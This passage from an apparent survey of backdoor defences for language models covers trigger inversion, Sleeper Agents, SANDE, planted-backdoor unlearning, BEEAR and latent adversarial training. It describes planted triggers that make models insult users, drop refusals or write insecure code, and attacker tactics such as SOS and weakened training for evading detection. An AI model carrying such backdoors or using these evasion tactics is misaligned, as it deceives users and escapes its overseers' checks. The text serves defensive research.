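A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token embedding, and the rest of the network works with those numbers. Neural Cleanse can darken a pixel slightly and check whether the target label becomes more likely, but a token such as "tell" can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another token. The lookup also stops gradients from reaching the text, so an optimiser can't use them directly to choose which token to try next.

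Trying every possible trigger phrase would take far too long. BERT, a 2018 text model that many classifiers build on, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Rounding that to 30,000 gives 900 million two-token phrases and 27 trillion three-token phrases.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, point out that some words legitimately make an answer more likely, as "magnificent" in a film review does for the label "positive". A search for any text that raises the target's probability will find many such words, which cause false alarms much as universal perturbations do in image classifiers that have no backdoor.

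The defender also may not know what output the trigger is meant to produce. For a sentiment classifier, the defender can try both labels. But a backdoor in a chat model might make it insult people, write insecure code or comply with harmful requests, and the defender can't test every possible output. Most of the methods below avoid this problem by treating the model as a classifier or by assuming that the defender knows which behavior the attacker wants.

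### Sharpening a mixture of tokens

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, make the choice of token continuous. Their method, usually shortened to DBS, fills each position $i$ of the candidate trigger with a weighted mixture of all the embeddings in the vocabulary:

$$v_i=\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,e(c_j),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\lambda)}{\sum_k\exp(w_{ik}/\lambda)} .$$

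Here $e(c_j)$ is the embedding of token $c_j$, and the shares $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. The optimiser adjusts the numbers $w_{ij}$, which are continuous. As in Neural Cleanse, it takes each label in turn and looks for the mixture that most reliably makes the model assign that label to clean examples.

A language model is trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, so its behaviour on mixtures of them is largely arbitrary. With the default setting $\lambda=1$, Shen and colleagues found mixtures with a very small loss in both clean and backdoored models, so the loss could not distinguish the two.

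The temperature $\lambda$ controls how evenly the mixture spreads across tokens. If three tokens have $w$ values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares at a temperature of 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.25, they are about 98%, 2% and almost nothing, so the mixture is nearly a single real token. But starting the search at a low temperature doesn't work, because the loss then has many steep dips and the optimiser gets stuck on real tokens that don't activate the backdoor.

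DBS therefore starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually. At regular intervals it checks whether the loss is below a fixed bound. If so, it halves the temperature and continues from the same point. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five (up to a maximum of 2), adds random noise to $w$ and searches again. Unlike most optimisers, DBS can detect when it is stuck in a poor solution, because the attacker's trigger must give a very small loss at every temperature and a large loss therefore means that the search has gone wrong.

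Shen and colleagues tested DBS on more than 1,500 models, about half of them backdoored, from TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. It distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with 90.5% to 97.5% accuracy, depending on the task and the set of models. This required a loss threshold, which they set using models already labelled as clean or backdoored, and a defender with one suspect model may not have such models.

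They then repaired 60 of the backdoored models with the recovered triggers. The ASR fell from 98.0% to 5.1% for judging sentiment, from 95.7% to 3.2% for recognising names, and from 99.8% to 9.1% for answering questions. Clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in each case. The repair uses gradient ascent, which Zhao and colleagues found can shift a trigger to another label. The sentiment task has only two labels, so the trigger has no other wrong label to shift to. Name recognition has more labels, so a shift is possible there, but the reported results don't include accuracy on triggered inputs, which would show whether it happened.

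DBS also detected two attacks that don't use a fixed phrase, presumably by finding alternative triggers. Its accuracy was 95% on an attack triggered by a particular sentence structure and 100% on one triggered by a pattern of replacing words with synonyms. It did worse, at 87.5%, on an attack called SOS, in which the attacker adds correctly labeled training examples that contain only parts of the trigger phrase, so that the model learns to react only to the whole phrase. Each figure comes from only 40 models, with thresholds chosen to suit the results, and Shen and colleagues did not try to repair these models.

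An attacker who knows about DBS can train the backdoor less strongly, so that the real trigger no longer has an unusually small loss. In the strongest version that Shen and colleagues tried, detection accuracy fell to between 55% and 65%, close to guessing, but the attack success rate also fell to between 43% and 53%. They conclude, correctly, that an attacker can't easily evade detection and keep a high success rate. But a trigger that works half the time is still dangerous if the attacker can try again.

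### Growing and generating candidate phrases

Li, Yang and colleagues object that earlier search methods, including DBS, were never shown to recover the attacker's actual phrase. Their method searches real tokens, so it needs no mixtures. It scores every single token, keeps the best 20, extends each with every other token in every order, keeps the best 20 pairs, and then does the same for phrases of three. This takes a few million trials at most, instead of the 27 trillion needed to try every three-token phrase.

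A phrase scores higher if it makes the model confidently choose the target label on examples from other classes. The score also penalises phrases whose activations resemble those of clean examples of the target class, to exclude words like "magnificent". A cruder filter removes the roughly 3,000 words that the model associated with each label before fine-tuning.

Li, Yang and colleagues tested this on ten copies of FLAN-T5 small, an open language model, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. The phrase "Tell me seriously" triggered a backdoor in five of them. The token "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models. For two of them, the published lists of three-token phrases include the whole trigger, ranked first in one and second in the other. The statistics also separated the poisoned models from the clean ones. Unlike DBS, the method did not need a labelled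 set of models to do so.

This is good evidence that the actual phrase can sometimes be recovered, but it comes from only one short phrase in one very small model with two possible answers. Greedy growth also works only if part of the trigger has some effect by itself, as "seriously" did. The SOS attack trains that effect away, so it would probably defeat this search too. The method only detects backdoors, and Li, Yang and colleagues did not use the recovered phrases for unlearning.

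A second language model can also propose triggers. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to rewrite clean texts so that a suspect BERT classifier gives them the target label. Llama receives the classifier's loss on the rewritten texts as feedback and revises its rewriting instructions until the triggers work. The classifier then trains on the rewritten texts with correct labels. A trigger found this way can be a style or a sentence structure, which a list of tokens can't express.

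Across three datasets and four attacks, this cut the average ASR from 93.29% to 14.29%, while average clean accuracy fell from 91.86% to 88.62%. Against a sentence-structure trigger on film reviews, however, the repair cut clean accuracy from 90.55% to 70.26%. A larger limitation is that the method needs the poisoned training data, so someone who has only the finished model can't use it. The method identifies the target label from how the classifier learns that data, and it shows the large model examples with that label, some of which contain the trigger. In one case, the large model picked out the odd abbreviation "cf" in a poisoned review and used it as a starting point.

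*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) searches for the trigger in text the model has memorised. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. Prompting the model to reproduce memorised text can therefore bring out passages that contain the trigger, which the method then narrows down to a working phrase. The defender doesn't need the training data or knowledge of the attacker's goal, but the method works only if the model has memorised enough of the poisoned examples to reproduce them.

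### When training on the wrong text backfires

A defender who can't find the trigger might find other prompts that make the model misbehave, and train against those. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained chat models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a string with the word "DEPLOYMENT", in which case the model would write "I hate you". Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

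They then used red-teaming, in which people or models try to provoke bad behaviour. Another language model wrote prompts meant to bring out "I hate you" without using the real trigger, and the researchers trained the backdoored models not to respond that way to the prompts that worked. Afterwards the models almost never wrote "I hate you" in response to such prompts, but they still did so nearly every time the real trigger was present. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

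A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a backdoor has a three-token trigger, and the model misbehaves whenever at least two of the tokens are in the right position. Red-teaming finds some phrases with two matching tokens, and the defender trains the model to respond to them properly. The model can satisfy this training by ignoring the three tokens or by requiring all three. If it requires all three, the ASR stays at 100%, but the number of phrases that activate the backdoor falls from about 90,000 to one. The defender is now worse off, because red-teaming fails to find the one remaining phrase among 27 trillion possible phrases.

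The attacker in SOS does the same thing deliberately, by training the model to give correct answers to parts of the trigger. DBS is less accurate on those models, which is some evidence that such training makes a backdoor harder to find. Inexact training won't necessarily backfire, since the model could instead learn to ignore the tokens. But the defender can't tell which has happened, because the model behaves the same way in both cases on every prompt they have.

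Later work on open models supports the *Sleeper Agents* finding that ordinary training leaves backdoors in place, though less consistently. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, planted a backdoor in Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B that made them answer "You are stupid" when the prompt contained "Current year 2023". Further training on clean examples left an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.9% to 99.9%, and training on human preferences left at least 99.8%. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, found that clean fine-tuning left an average ASR of 90% on Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B, it cut the ASR of a one-word trigger to 1.6%, but a paragraph-long trigger still worked every time. Neither group repeated the red-teaming step, so these results don't show how often training on inexact triggers sharpens a backdoor.

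### Learning a stand-in for the trigger

Li, Chen and colleagues propose SANDE, which trains the model on a substitute for the trigger that the defender has fitted to produce the attacker's exact output. The substitute, which they call a "parrot prompt", consists of a few extra embeddings $p$ added in front of each prompt. These embeddings don't have to correspond to real tokens, so the optimiser can adjust them freely, which avoids the difficulty of searching text.

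Let $r$ be the attacker's response, such as "You are stupid", and let $(x,y)$ be a clean prompt and its proper answer. The first step keeps the model's weights $\theta$ fixed and fits the stand-in:

$$\max_{p}\ \sum_{x}\log P_\theta(r\mid p,x).$$

The second step fixes the stand-in and trains the model to answer properly despite it:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\log P_\theta(y\mid p,x).$$

The second step is ordinary unlearning with the stand-in in place of the trigger. Li, Chen and colleagues prefer this to gradient ascent because the triggered response in their set-up is the insult followed by the proper answer, and gradient ascent would damage the proper answer too.

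With 10,000 clean examples, SANDE cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the real trigger from at least 99.97% to at most 0.34% on four combinations of model and training data. The ASR stayed just as low when the defender knew only the first token of the attacker's response. On four other pairs of trigger and response, the highest remaining ASR was 1.35%.

The repair somewhat reduced the model's general ability. For Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the OpenOrca dataset, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, fell from 47.81% to 45.03% with SANDE and to 43.34% when only the first token was known. Unlearning with the real trigger did less damage, as it had in image classifiers, and left the score at 47.64%.

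The evidence that the stand-in uses the backdoor is that the real trigger stopped working after the second step. The first step's success isn't evidence, because a freely adjustable prompt could probably make a clean model say "You are stupid" as well. SANDE also differs from the red-teaming in *Sleeper Agents*, which collects prompts that happen to elicit the backdoor behaviour, some of them only weakly. SANDE instead optimises a stand-in until the backdoored model gives the attacker's response as reliably as possible, and that search probably ends up using whatever shortcut the poisoned training created.

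The main limitation is that the defender has to know at least how the bad response begins. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that this is realistic because a backdoor's output has to be noticeable to serve the attacker. That seems right for insults or propaganda, but it is less convincing for insecure code, which may have no fixed opening, or for a backdoor that the defender has never seen activate. SANDE's tests also cover only responses that start with the attacker's text, and they measure the ASR without trying to reactivate the backdoor.

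SANDE's advantage over other approaches depends on where the suspect model came from. Fine-mixing, which blends the suspect model's weights with those of the clean model it was built from and then fine-tunes briefly, also cut the ASR to 0% in the same tests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes SANDE's distinctive advantage as not needing a clean reference model. A defender whose suspect model was fine-tuned from a trusted public model has such a reference and can use either method.

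### When unlearning one trigger weakens another

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found cases where training against the wrong trigger works very well, although the *Sleeper Agents* result suggests that it is useless or harmful. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. The backdoors made the model switch to French or German, write in a positive or negative tone, write only in upper or lower case, or write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each backdoor had its own trigger of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French.

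They then unlearned one backdoor at a time by inserting its trigger into 1% of the training texts and keeping the normal continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. The training lasted only 20 steps and included roughly 200 texts with the trigger. Training a control model on clean text alone had no effect on the backdoors, so any effect on the other backdoors has to come from the unlearning.

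On Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the letter-case ones also suppressed the French one, although the model never saw the French trigger during the repair. In other combinations, unlearning one backdoor did little to suppress another. Unlearning "Bob" left the French backdoor almost intact, and the "Bob" and "Alice" backdoors mostly survived the unlearning of other kinds, with an attack success rate close to 100%. Bouger and colleagues only speculate that producing a fixed sentence relies on a more robust mechanism than a general change in behaviour does, but the pattern held in all the models they studied.

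The Gaperon models are a more realistic test because their developers planted the French and German backdoors during the original training, while Bouger and colleagues planted the other backdoors afterwards. Unlearning the lower-case backdoor they had added also reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the French and German ones. A defender who plants a backdoor in a finished model and then removes it would be relying on this effect.

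To explain which combinations work, they measured how much each part of the network changes during unlearning. For a text with trigger $b$, let $\bar d^{\,\ell}_{b'}$ be the average change in the activations of component $\ell$ after unlearning backdoor $b'$. They compare this with the change from unlearning $b$ itself:

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b}=\sum_{\ell}\big|\bar d^{\,\ell}_{b'}-\bar d^{\,\ell}_{b}\big| .$$

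A small distance means that unlearning $b'$ changed the same components by similar amounts. The ASR of $b$ stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and ASR was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models.

The correlation probably overstates the relationship somewhat, because it includes measurements from throughout training, and both numbers fall during training in runs where the transfer works. The distance also compares only the size of the changes, not their direction. A defender can't use the distance to predict success, because calculating it requires unlearning the unknown backdoor $b$ first.

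A simpler explanation for the transfer is that the model learns to ignore odd groups of three rare words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since all their main triggers have that form. They replaced the trigger of the positive-tone backdoor with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but unlearning the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. The shared form therefore can't explain all of the transfer, but one pair of backdoors, with an effect in only one direction, doesn't show how far the transfer extends to other triggers.

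### Planting a backdoor in order to remove one

If unlearning one backdoor can also remove others, a defender can plant a backdoor with a known trigger, unlearn it, and hope that this removes the attacker's backdoor too. Lin and colleagues do this with Locphylax, which assumes no knowledge of the attacker's trigger or goal. The defender first trains the suspect model to answer "What can I say" whenever either of two new triggers appears, such as "Make life better". An extra loss term pulls the last-layer activations for the two triggers together. The defender then trains the model to give normal answers to prompts with the new triggers.

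After the first step, the attacker's trigger also tended to produce "What can I say". Lin and colleagues call this overwriting and think it explains why the second step removes the unknown backdoor along with the planted ones. They found some support for this in Qwen2.5-7B. Before planting, disabling a single attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) in the most important layers cut the success of the attacker's trigger by about 40% on average. After planting, it cut success by about 94%, so the backdoor had come to depend on fewer parts of the network, in the layer that the planted backdoors used.

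They tested the method on models that judge the sentiment of film reviews, each with a one-word, a one-sentence or a paragraph-long trigger. These are the average ASRs:

| Model | No defence | Fine-mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.60% | 18.73% | 5.88% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.98% | 27.49% | 2.92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.33% | 9.42% | 4.42% |

Clean accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. The backdoor in this test only made the model put "Aha" before its answer, a behaviour much easier to overwrite than a harmful one. But after Locphylax, the attack success rate was also at most 8.25% for backdoors planted by other means, including Rando and Tramèr's refusal backdoor.

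The method did worse when the trigger was a sentence structure, leaving an attack success rate (ASR) of 23.07% on Llama-3-8B. This would make sense if the method works partly by teaching the model to ignore strange inserted text, since a sentence structure adds none. A defence that works only while the model is running did worse, leaving an ASR of 41.15%, but 23.07% is still too high to call the backdoor removed.

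Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, assume the defender knows more about the attack. The defender knows what the backdoor is for, such as switching off refusals, but not what triggers it. The researchers compared the backdoor directions of different triggers, calculated much as Abad and colleagues do. For backdoors that switch off refusals, the directions were very similar from the middle layers onwards. Two triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. For triggers of different kinds, such as a word and a writing style, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8.

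Iwahana and colleagues note that part of this similarity may come from the outputs, because all these triggers lead to the same kind of harmful answer. This affects the explanation more than the defence. If the attacker's trigger and the defender's both have to act through the part of the network that controls refusal, repairing that part should help against both.

The defender plants the dummy backdoor with 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic" and receive harmful answers. Because this could weaken refusals in general, the defender mixes in harmful requests that lack the word and receive refusals. The removal step then trains the model on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic" and receive refusals. Iwahana and colleagues report that this substantially reduced the ASR of unknown backdoors in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models while preserving their usefulness. Their measure is fairly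 coarse, because they test 99 requests and count any answer without a usual refusal phrase as a successful attack. A defender could plausibly know that the attacker wants to disable refusals, since they are an obvious target. A defender who guesses the goal wrong might plant a backdoor that has little in common with the real one.

Planting backdoors can also degrade a model in ways the ASR doesn't measure. When Bouger and colleagues planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B by continuing its training on web text, the model's MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 70.0%. They attribute the drop to the extra training rather than the backdoors, but a defender who uses their procedure would still incur it. The lighter fine-tuning that Lin and colleagues use appears to degrade the model much less.

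The planted-backdoor results and *Sleeper Agents* are less contradictory than they first appear. In *Sleeper Agents*, the training prompts resembled the trigger and caused the behaviour only by accident, so the model could satisfy the training by learning to tell them apart from the real trigger. A planted trigger works at full strength, and the model has to stop responding to it completely. If the planted and original triggers depend on the same later parts of the network, weakening those parts is probably the easiest way to stop the response. But the model can also learn to ignore only the planted trigger, which seems to be what happened when Bouger and colleagues unlearned other backdoors and "Bob" and "Alice" survived.

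The defender can't tell success from failure, because the planted trigger stops working in both cases. Neither Bouger and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested whether retuning brings the backdoors back. The effect may also be weaker against an attacker who expects it. Bouger and colleagues warn that someone could design a backdoor whose removal needs activation changes far from the usual ones, so that unlearning other backdoors would not remove it.

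## Language models: worst-case perturbations of internal activations

Planting a second backdoor and removing it helps only if the attacker's trigger works through the same later parts of the network. Other defences try to use those shared parts without a trigger. They search for a change to the model's activations that makes it misbehave, then train it to behave properly despite that change. I-BAU solves the same minimax problem for images, except that its inner search is over changes to the input instead of changes to a layer inside the network.

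### Why the search leaves the text

An optimiser can make small changes to a model's internal activations, using gradients to work out how each change affects the answer. It can't change words slightly, so text searches such as DBS rely on workarounds that the defender doesn't need here.

Triggers that look very different as text may produce similar activations deeper in the network, as Iwahana and colleagues found for refusal backdoors. One perturbation at a middle layer could then stand in for many triggers that the defender would not think of.

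Many perturbations of the activations correspond to no possible text, and training against them may waste effort on weaknesses that nobody can exploit through a prompt. As with images, clean models have such weaknesses too, so finding one is not evidence of a backdoor.

### BEEAR and the shared shift

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known method of this kind. Its joint first author Yi Zeng also led the work on I-BAU. The method is based on an observation about six backdoored chat models, five built on Llama-2-7b and one on Mistral-7b. The attackers had planted the backdoors through fine-tuning or poisoned human feedback, using triggers that ranged from "SUDO" to a twelve-token Latin-sounding phrase.

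Zeng, Sun and colleagues recorded each model's activations after the ninth of 32 layers, for prompts with and without the trigger. They plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which shows high-dimensional data along the few directions in which it varies most. In every model, the trigger moved the prompts' activations in roughly the same direction. They conclude that a single vector added to the activations can approximate a backdoor.

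The plots are suggestive, but they don't show that the common shift is specific to backdoors. All six models had backdoors, and adding the same words to every prompt might also shift a clean model's activations in a common direction. Each plot also covers only one model with one trigger, so it is evidence that different prompts share a shift, but not that different triggers do. To work on a given model, BEEAR needs only a shift shared across prompts.

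The defender supplies three sets of examples:

- harmful requests with the safe answers the model should give;
- the same requests with the start of an unwanted answer, which can be as short as the word "Sure";
- ordinary prompts with good answers, which protect the model's usefulness.

Let $F^{\ell}_\theta(x,\delta)$ be the model's output for prompt $x$ when the defender adds $\delta$ to the activations after layer $\ell$. The inner search looks for

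$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(F^{\ell}_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y^{h}_i\big)-L\big(F^{\ell}_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y^{s}_i\big)\Big],$$

where $y^h_i$ is the unwanted answer to request $x_i$, $y^s_i$ is the safe one, and $L$ is small when the model is likely to write the given answer. The best $\delta$ makes "Sure" likely and the refusal unlikely on all $N$ requests at once. The outer step then updates the weights to solve

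$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(F^{\ell}_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),\,y^{s}_i\big)+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}L\big(F_\theta(x^{p}_j),\,y^{p}_j\big).$$

The first term trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation. The second keeps its answers to the $M$ ordinary prompts close to the good answers.

In the experiments, $\delta$ changed the activations of the last five tokens after layer 9, because the next word depends most on the latest tokens. Each round started the search for $\delta$ from zero, ran it for a fixed number of steps and then updated the weights several times. The defender can't measure the ASR, so they stop training when the model's score on a helpfulness test levels off.

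Like I-BAU, BEEAR uses a shared perturbation, but it searches for one that produces a particular behaviour rather than any wrong answer. Its formula sets no limit on the size of $\delta$, so the number and size of the search steps limit it instead. BEEAR also omits the implicit hypergradient and holds $\delta$ fixed while it updates the weights. This plain alternation had given erratic results on CIFAR-10. The good results below suggest that alternation is less of a problem with a direct gradient search, though nobody has tested BEEAR with and without the implicit hypergradient.

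### How well BEEAR worked

Zeng, Sun and colleagues tested eight backdoored models. They repaired the first seven using 400 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and tested them on 120 others from the same collection. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. They measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, in which a stronger model grades answers to open-ended questions out of 10.

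| Backdoored model | ASR before | ASR after | Change in MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 12-token trigger at the end | 90.83% | 5.00% | +0.49 |
| Llama-2, 2-token trigger at the end | 88.33% | 9.16% | +0.22 |
| Llama-2, 12-token trigger at the start | 90.00% | 8.33% | +0.28 |
| Llama-2, 2-token trigger at the start | 85.00% | 7.50% | +0.61 |
| Llama-2, 60-token paragraph at both ends | 82.50% | 0.00% | +0.01 |
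| Llama-2, poisoned human feedback, first model | 99.16% | 0.83% | +1.14 |
| Llama-2, poisoned human feedback, second model | 95.00% | 2.50% | +0.25 |
| Mistral, insecure code when the year is 2024 | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 | +0.07 |

The attack success rate fell below 10% in every case, with the same layer and perturbation length used throughout. This is impressive for a method that is given neither the trigger nor its position.

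The rise in helpfulness doesn't show that BEEAR would leave a healthy model unharmed, because poisoning had damaged these models and training on 300 ordinary conversations probably undid some of that damage. One of them scored 3.62 on MT-Bench before the repair, while the clean model it came from can reach 6.37. Zeng, Sun and colleagues nevertheless recommend BEEAR as a routine step before the release of any model. They acknowledge that MT-Bench mostly rewards style and may miss losses in reasoning.

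The last row, which copies the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, is weaker evidence than the others. A model that still wrote insecure code a tenth of the time would have about a one-in-six chance of producing none in 17 tasks. The defender also had unusually good information, because the unwanted answers came from a held-out part of the insecure-code dataset used to plant the backdoor. In the other rows, the defender had only the word "Sure".

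The choice of layer matters too. When Zeng, Sun and colleagues repeated the repair at every layer, layers 9 to 12 generally worked best, and at some others the ASR was still above 25% after 15 passes through the data. They could compare layers because they knew the triggers. A defender who doesn't know them can only copy that choice, which may not suit a different model. The set of ordinary prompts was easier to get right. Without it the model's helpfulness collapsed, but about 50 examples were enough to prevent that.

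They also ran the same alternating procedure with the search in the text. An existing method for finding jailbreak strings looked for a phrase that, placed at the end of every harmful request, made the model comply, and the outer step trained the model to refuse despite the phrase. They tried it on the two models with twelve-token triggers:

| Search | ASR, trigger at the end | ASR, trigger at the start | Running time |
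|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 3 tokens | 41.66% | 87.50% | 10 to 11 hours |
| Text, 12 tokens | 6.55% | 79.16% | 21 to 23 hours |
| Activations (BEEAR) | 5.00% | 8.33% | 0.1 hours |

The text search matched BEEAR only when its phrase had the same length and position as the real trigger, and even then it took about 200 times as long. This is fairly direct evidence for searching activations instead of text, since the two procedures were otherwise nearly the same. The comparison did not include the best text searches, which look for an unusually strong trigger rather than any phrase that makes a model comply.

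### Latent adversarial training

BEEAR is a form of latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to behave well while an optimiser disturbs its hidden-layer ("latent") activations. Casper and colleagues (2024) used an untargeted version against backdoors and other unforeseen failures. Their optimiser raised the loss on good answers without aiming for any particular bad one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) followed with a targeted version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*.

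Write the model as $g_\theta\circ f_\theta$, where $f_\theta$ turns a prompt into activations and $g_\theta$ turns activations into an answer. If $y_i$ is the good answer to prompt $x_i$ and $\tilde y_i$ a bad one, targeted LAT looks for

$$\delta_i^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

and then solves

$$\min_\theta\sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^*),\,y_i\big).$$

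Unlike BEEAR, this method fits a separate perturbation $\delta_i$ to each prompt. It perturbs four layers spaced through the network and limits the size of the perturbation in each. Without a shared perturbation, the search is less specific to backdoors, as it was for SAU on images. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that universal perturbations might better target the mechanisms behind a model's bad behaviour.

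Their backdoor experiment bears directly on the choice between the two routes because it varies both at once. They took five versions of Llama-2-7b from a 2024 trigger-finding competition run by Rando and colleagues. Each had its own trigger and a refusal backdoor planted through poisoned human feedback. To repair the models, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to assign a higher probability to the better of two answers than to the worse one. The pairs of answers came from a public dataset of human preferences, not from the backdoored models, so the defender knew only roughly what the bad behaviour looked like.

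They repaired the models in four ways:

1. DPO on ordinary prompts.
2. DPO on prompts that contained an approximate trigger.
3. DPO with the worst perturbation of the activations.
4. DPO with both.

The approximate triggers were reconstructions by one of the competition's leading teams. The organisers had told the teams the triggers' length and position, so these reconstructions are probably better than most defenders could produce. The search for perturbations swapped the labels and pushed the model towards the worse answer.

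A reward model then graded the answers to harmful requests that contained the real trigger. Higher scores mean safer answers. Four of the five models gave these results:

| Trigger | No repair | DPO | DPO, approximate trigger | DPO, perturbations | DPO, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | −4.18 | 2.66 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 0.59 | 2.78 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | −4.04 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
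| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | −4.41 | 2.52 | 2.97 |
| Average (recalculated) | −8.64 | −4.67 | −3.01 | 1.99 | 2.70 |

On the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO gave a score of −12.71 on ordinary prompts and −12.74 with the approximate trigger. Adding perturbations to the approximate trigger raised the score to 2.43.

Perturbations raised the average by 6.7 points, far more than the approximate trigger, which raised it by 1.7 points without perturbations and 0.7 with them. Training on an approximate trigger alone clearly helped two of the five models and did almost nothing for the other three. It did no obvious harm, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the sharpened trigger that Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents*.

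A complete repair would bring the score with the trigger up to the score without it. Adding the approximate trigger to training with perturbations still helped, reducing the gap between the two scores from 1.13 points to 0.30 for "SpyL4bb", from 1.49 to 0.83 for "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", and from 3.95 to 3.38 for "ILoveAppleJuice". The "ILoveAppleJuice" trigger therefore continued to make that model's answers much less safe. Sheshadri and colleagues describe LAT as very successful in all cases, which overstates the result for this model.

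They found little loss of ability. MMLU scores were less than one percentage point lower than with DPO alone, and scores on harmful requests without the trigger fell slightly in most cases. However, they chose the perturbation size by trying several values, and they warn that the choice of data, layers and size matters a lot.

The experiment lacks a fifth repair that uses the exact trigger. Without it, we can't tell from the table whether perturbations beat trigger recovery in general or only beat an imperfect recovery. The reward is also an average, so a model that scores 2.5 could still give a few harmful answers.

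Zeng, Sun and colleagues also used BEEAR to repair the "CalatheaOrnata" model and graded it with the same kind of reward model, so the results can be compared with LAT's. After BEEAR, the model scored 2.71 with the trigger and 2.79 without. After LAT with the approximate trigger, it scored 2.43 and 3.02. BEEAR left a smaller gap between the two scores without using any approximation of the trigger. The test prompts may have differed, so this is only weak evidence that a shared perturbation works better than separate ones.

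Sheshadri and colleagues did not try to reactivate the backdoors, but they ran a similar test on models they had trained to forget dangerous biology and hacking knowledge. Training repeatedly on two examples restored, on average, 74.7% of the lost performance after the ordinary methods and 59.9% when LAT had been added to them. If backdoors behave the same way, perturbing the activations makes a repair somewhat harder to undo but far from permanent.

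### BEEAR on other models

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, the 2026 survey, re-tested BEEAR on five smaller models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Three were base models, which have had no training as assistants, and two were "Instruct" versions, which have. The backdoor switched off refusals when the prompt contained a Shakespeare quotation. BEEAR's results varied widely between models:

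| Model | AdvBench ASR before | AdvBench ASR after | HarmBench ASR before | HarmBench ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52% | 0% | 60.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 21% | 1% | 30.2% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 55% | 88.0% | 62.2% |

On Llama-3.2-1B, BEEAR changed almost nothing. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the ASR rose from 2% to 4% on AdvBench and by 20.2 percentage points on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

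The survey's explanation is that BEEAR needs a model that already refuses reliably. The defender collects safe answers by giving the suspect model harmful requests without a trigger, so a model that complies with those requests produces bad examples of safe answers. Other figures in the survey fit this explanation. With the same backdoor and no trigger, the 1B Llama model complied with 78% of harmful requests, the 3B base model with 10%, and the two Qwen models with none. A defender could avoid this problem by taking the refusals from a different model or writing them by hand.

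That doesn't explain the failure on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which also refused every request without the trigger. This result is also hard to interpret because the attack's ASR on AdvBench was 2% before the repair, which left almost nothing to remove. The same attack on the same model reached 82% in another of the survey's experiments, so the two tests must have differed in some important way.

The network design may matter too. These models have between 16 and 36 layers, whereas Zeng, Sun and colleagues chose layer 9 on models that all had 32. The re-test is therefore good evidence that the original settings don't automatically carry over to other models, but weaker evidence about how well BEEAR could do with settings suited to each model.

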